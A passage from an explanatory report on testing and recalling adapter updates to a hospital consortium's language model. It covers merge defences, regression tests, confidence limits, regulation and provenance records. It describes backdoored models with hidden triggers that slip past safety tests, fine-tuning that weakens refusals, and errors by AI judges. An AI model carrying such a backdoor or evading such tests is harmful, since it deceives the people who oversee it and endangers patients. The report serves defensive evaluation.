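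One defence is to merge layers selectively. SafeMERGE, which Aladin Djuhera and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares each layer's update with the direction in which safety training moved the weights. If a layer deviates too far, the method blends it with the matching layer of a safer model. It leaves most layers unchanged. Blending may weaken the new skill, and a harmful effect spread thinly over many layers could leave each one below the cut-off.

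Another defence uses safety examples to decide how much of each model to include in the merge. When Li and colleagues tried it on altered models, it gave almost all the weight to one of the two, so the models were in effect not merged. The resulting model still needs to be tested, whichever defence is used.

### A test procedure for the consortium

The consortium needs regression tests, which repeat the same checks after every change to find out whether anything has got worse. They could work as follows:

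1. Fix the standard before anyone sees the update. It should name the test prompts, the languages, the method of scoring and the limits. Besides the 1,000 harmful requests, it should include open questions, ordinary requests that the model ought to answer, and letters with known allergies and medicines. Somebody other than the contributor should keep part of the test secret, or a member could train its adapter on the test.
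2. Test the exact combination that people will use. This includes the base model, every adapter and its strength, the numerical precision, the chat template and the system prompt. Ten adapters can form 1,023 different combinations, so the consortium should approve a few and forbid the rest.
3. Run the same tests on the original base model. Comparing each update only with the previous one allows a slow decline. If every release may comply with three more requests than the last, ten releases could raise the count from 12 to 42.
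4. Release the update in stages. One hospital could use it for drafts that doctors check before the others install it. If the model makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 summaries, 3,000 checked summaries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
5. Keep the previous version ready, with its configuration and template, and agree beforehand which results will trigger a return to it. Staff should practise the switch.

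The comparison in step 3 should look at individual requests as well as totals. Suppose the base complies with 12 requests and the updated model with 20, which is just within the limit. If the updated model complies with 14 requests that the base refused and refuses six that the base complied with, chance alone would produce a split at least this unfavourable about 6% of the time. If it complies with eight that the base refused and still complies with all of the original 12, the probability falls to 0.4%. The second result is much stronger evidence that the adapter weakened the model, although the totals are the same.

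### What a clean result proves

Even a test without any failures leaves room for some. The limit comes from the same calculation as for a scanner's false alarms. After n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or roughly 1,000 failures in 100,000 similar uses. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The consortium's own standard is looser, because a model that complies with exactly 20 of 1,000 requests could have a true compliance rate of up to 2.9%.

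The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Three hundred versions of the same ten requests are closer to ten tests than to 300, and tests in English reveal little about how the model will behave in a hospital that works in another language. A model's answers can also vary between attempts. If it complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten attempts have a 35% chance.

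Scoring errors also make test results less reliable. If an AI judge misses 30% of harmful answers, finding none in 300 answers limits the true rate of harmful answers to about 1.4% instead of 1%. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two AI judges score the same 100 answers, the judges agreed only moderately. People should therefore check a sample of the scores, including answers the judge marked safe.

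Passing a safety test also puts no upper bound on how often a model will fail when a prompt contains a trigger the testers don't know about. Qi and colleagues built a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the trigger, only slightly more than the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of requests with it. Testing thousands more requests without the trigger would only have made the 4.2% estimate more precise.

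### When a change needs a new assessment

The law doesn't always require new tests after a model changes. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models set an indicative threshold based on computation. An institution that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Those duties, such as documentation, cover only the modification, though stricter rules apply to the most powerful models.

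An adapter will almost never reach this threshold. If the consortium's base model resembles the 8-billion-weight model in the export-control example, its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Training an adapter with three passes over 8,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each would take at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, 200,000 times fewer than the threshold. Yet the experiments with 100 harmless examples show that far less training can seriously weaken refusals. The threshold determines who has a provider's duties but does not measure safety.

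The EU's AI Act has a different rule for high-risk systems, which include some medical devices. These need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Most of these duties have yet to take effect. The rule suits adapters better than the computing criterion because it depends on the change's effects, but the institution has to test the change to learn what they are.

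The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For example, a plan might allow retraining every three months on new letters from the same hospitals if the model misses no more allergies than before. Such a plan would probably not cover an adapter from a foreign partner unless the manufacturer had included it.

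AI developers set their own rules for their most capable models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by existing safeguards. Its examples include releasing a model's weights, allowing customers to fine-tune it, and making small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. The framework covers only OpenAI's own deployments and focuses on dangerous capabilities. Even if similar rules applied to a hospital's model, an adapter that weakened the model's refusals without adding a dangerous capability might not trigger a review.

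Passing a safety assessment in one country doesn't automatically count in others, although an EU conformity assessment is valid throughout the Union. The AI Act also lets testing bodies outside the EU carry out assessments if the EU has an agreement with their country. FDA authorisation does not replace the European procedure. Australia's medical regulator can use approvals from the EU, the United States and some other places as evidence, but makes its own decision. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share an audit programme for medical device manufacturers. The audits examine how a company manages quality, but don't certify that a particular model is safe.

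The consortium's members can agree to accept one another's tests for their own purposes, even where regulators require separate ones. The testing institution should share the prompts, settings and the model's complete answers so a recipient can repeat a sample of the tests. Each hospital would still have to test the model in its own language and with its own software.

### Recalling an update that others have copied

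A faulty adapter is hard to trace because it can be copied without any record, and merging it into other weights creates a file with a different digest. The hospital that made the adapter can tell its nine direct recipients to stop using it, but may not know who received it from them. If 90% of the institutions at each step pass on the warning, it will reach about 73% of those three steps away.

Later training makes a faulty update harder to subtract. The recipient must also know the exact strength at which the update was applied, and compression prevents exact removal. It is usually safer to rebuild the model from the original base and the remaining adapters, then repeat the safety tests.

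If the records are missing, an investigator with the full weights can look for traces of the faulty update ΔW in a merged model W:

share = ((W − W₀) · ΔW) / ‖ΔW‖²

A value near 1 suggests that the model contains the faulty update at full strength, and a value near 0.1 would fit an average of ten adapters that includes it. This works only if the other changes are largely unrelated to the faulty one. Adapters that several hospitals trained for the same task may be similar enough to cause a false alarm.

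A recall needs to cover training examples written by a misaligned model as well as the model's weights, because other models trained on those examples may inherit the problem. Comparing their weights with the faulty update may not reveal it. The consortium therefore needs to record which model generated each set of text and which models later trained on it.

A bill of materials lists what went into a model, but a recall also requires records of where the model went. Every member should keep:

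- the digest of each version it sent or received, with the date, the other party and a contact who can act on a warning;
- the digest of every merged or compressed model it made, with the components, their strengths and the software used;
- the systems in which each model runs, including backups and test machines;
- the text each model generated for training, and the models trained on it;
- every withdrawal notice, and written confirmation that each recipient acted on it.

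The agreement should require members to pass these duties on to anyone they give the model to. It should also set deadlines, such as 24 hours to stop using a faulty adapter and a week to trace the models made from it. A practice recall with a harmless adapter would show which copies the members can't find.
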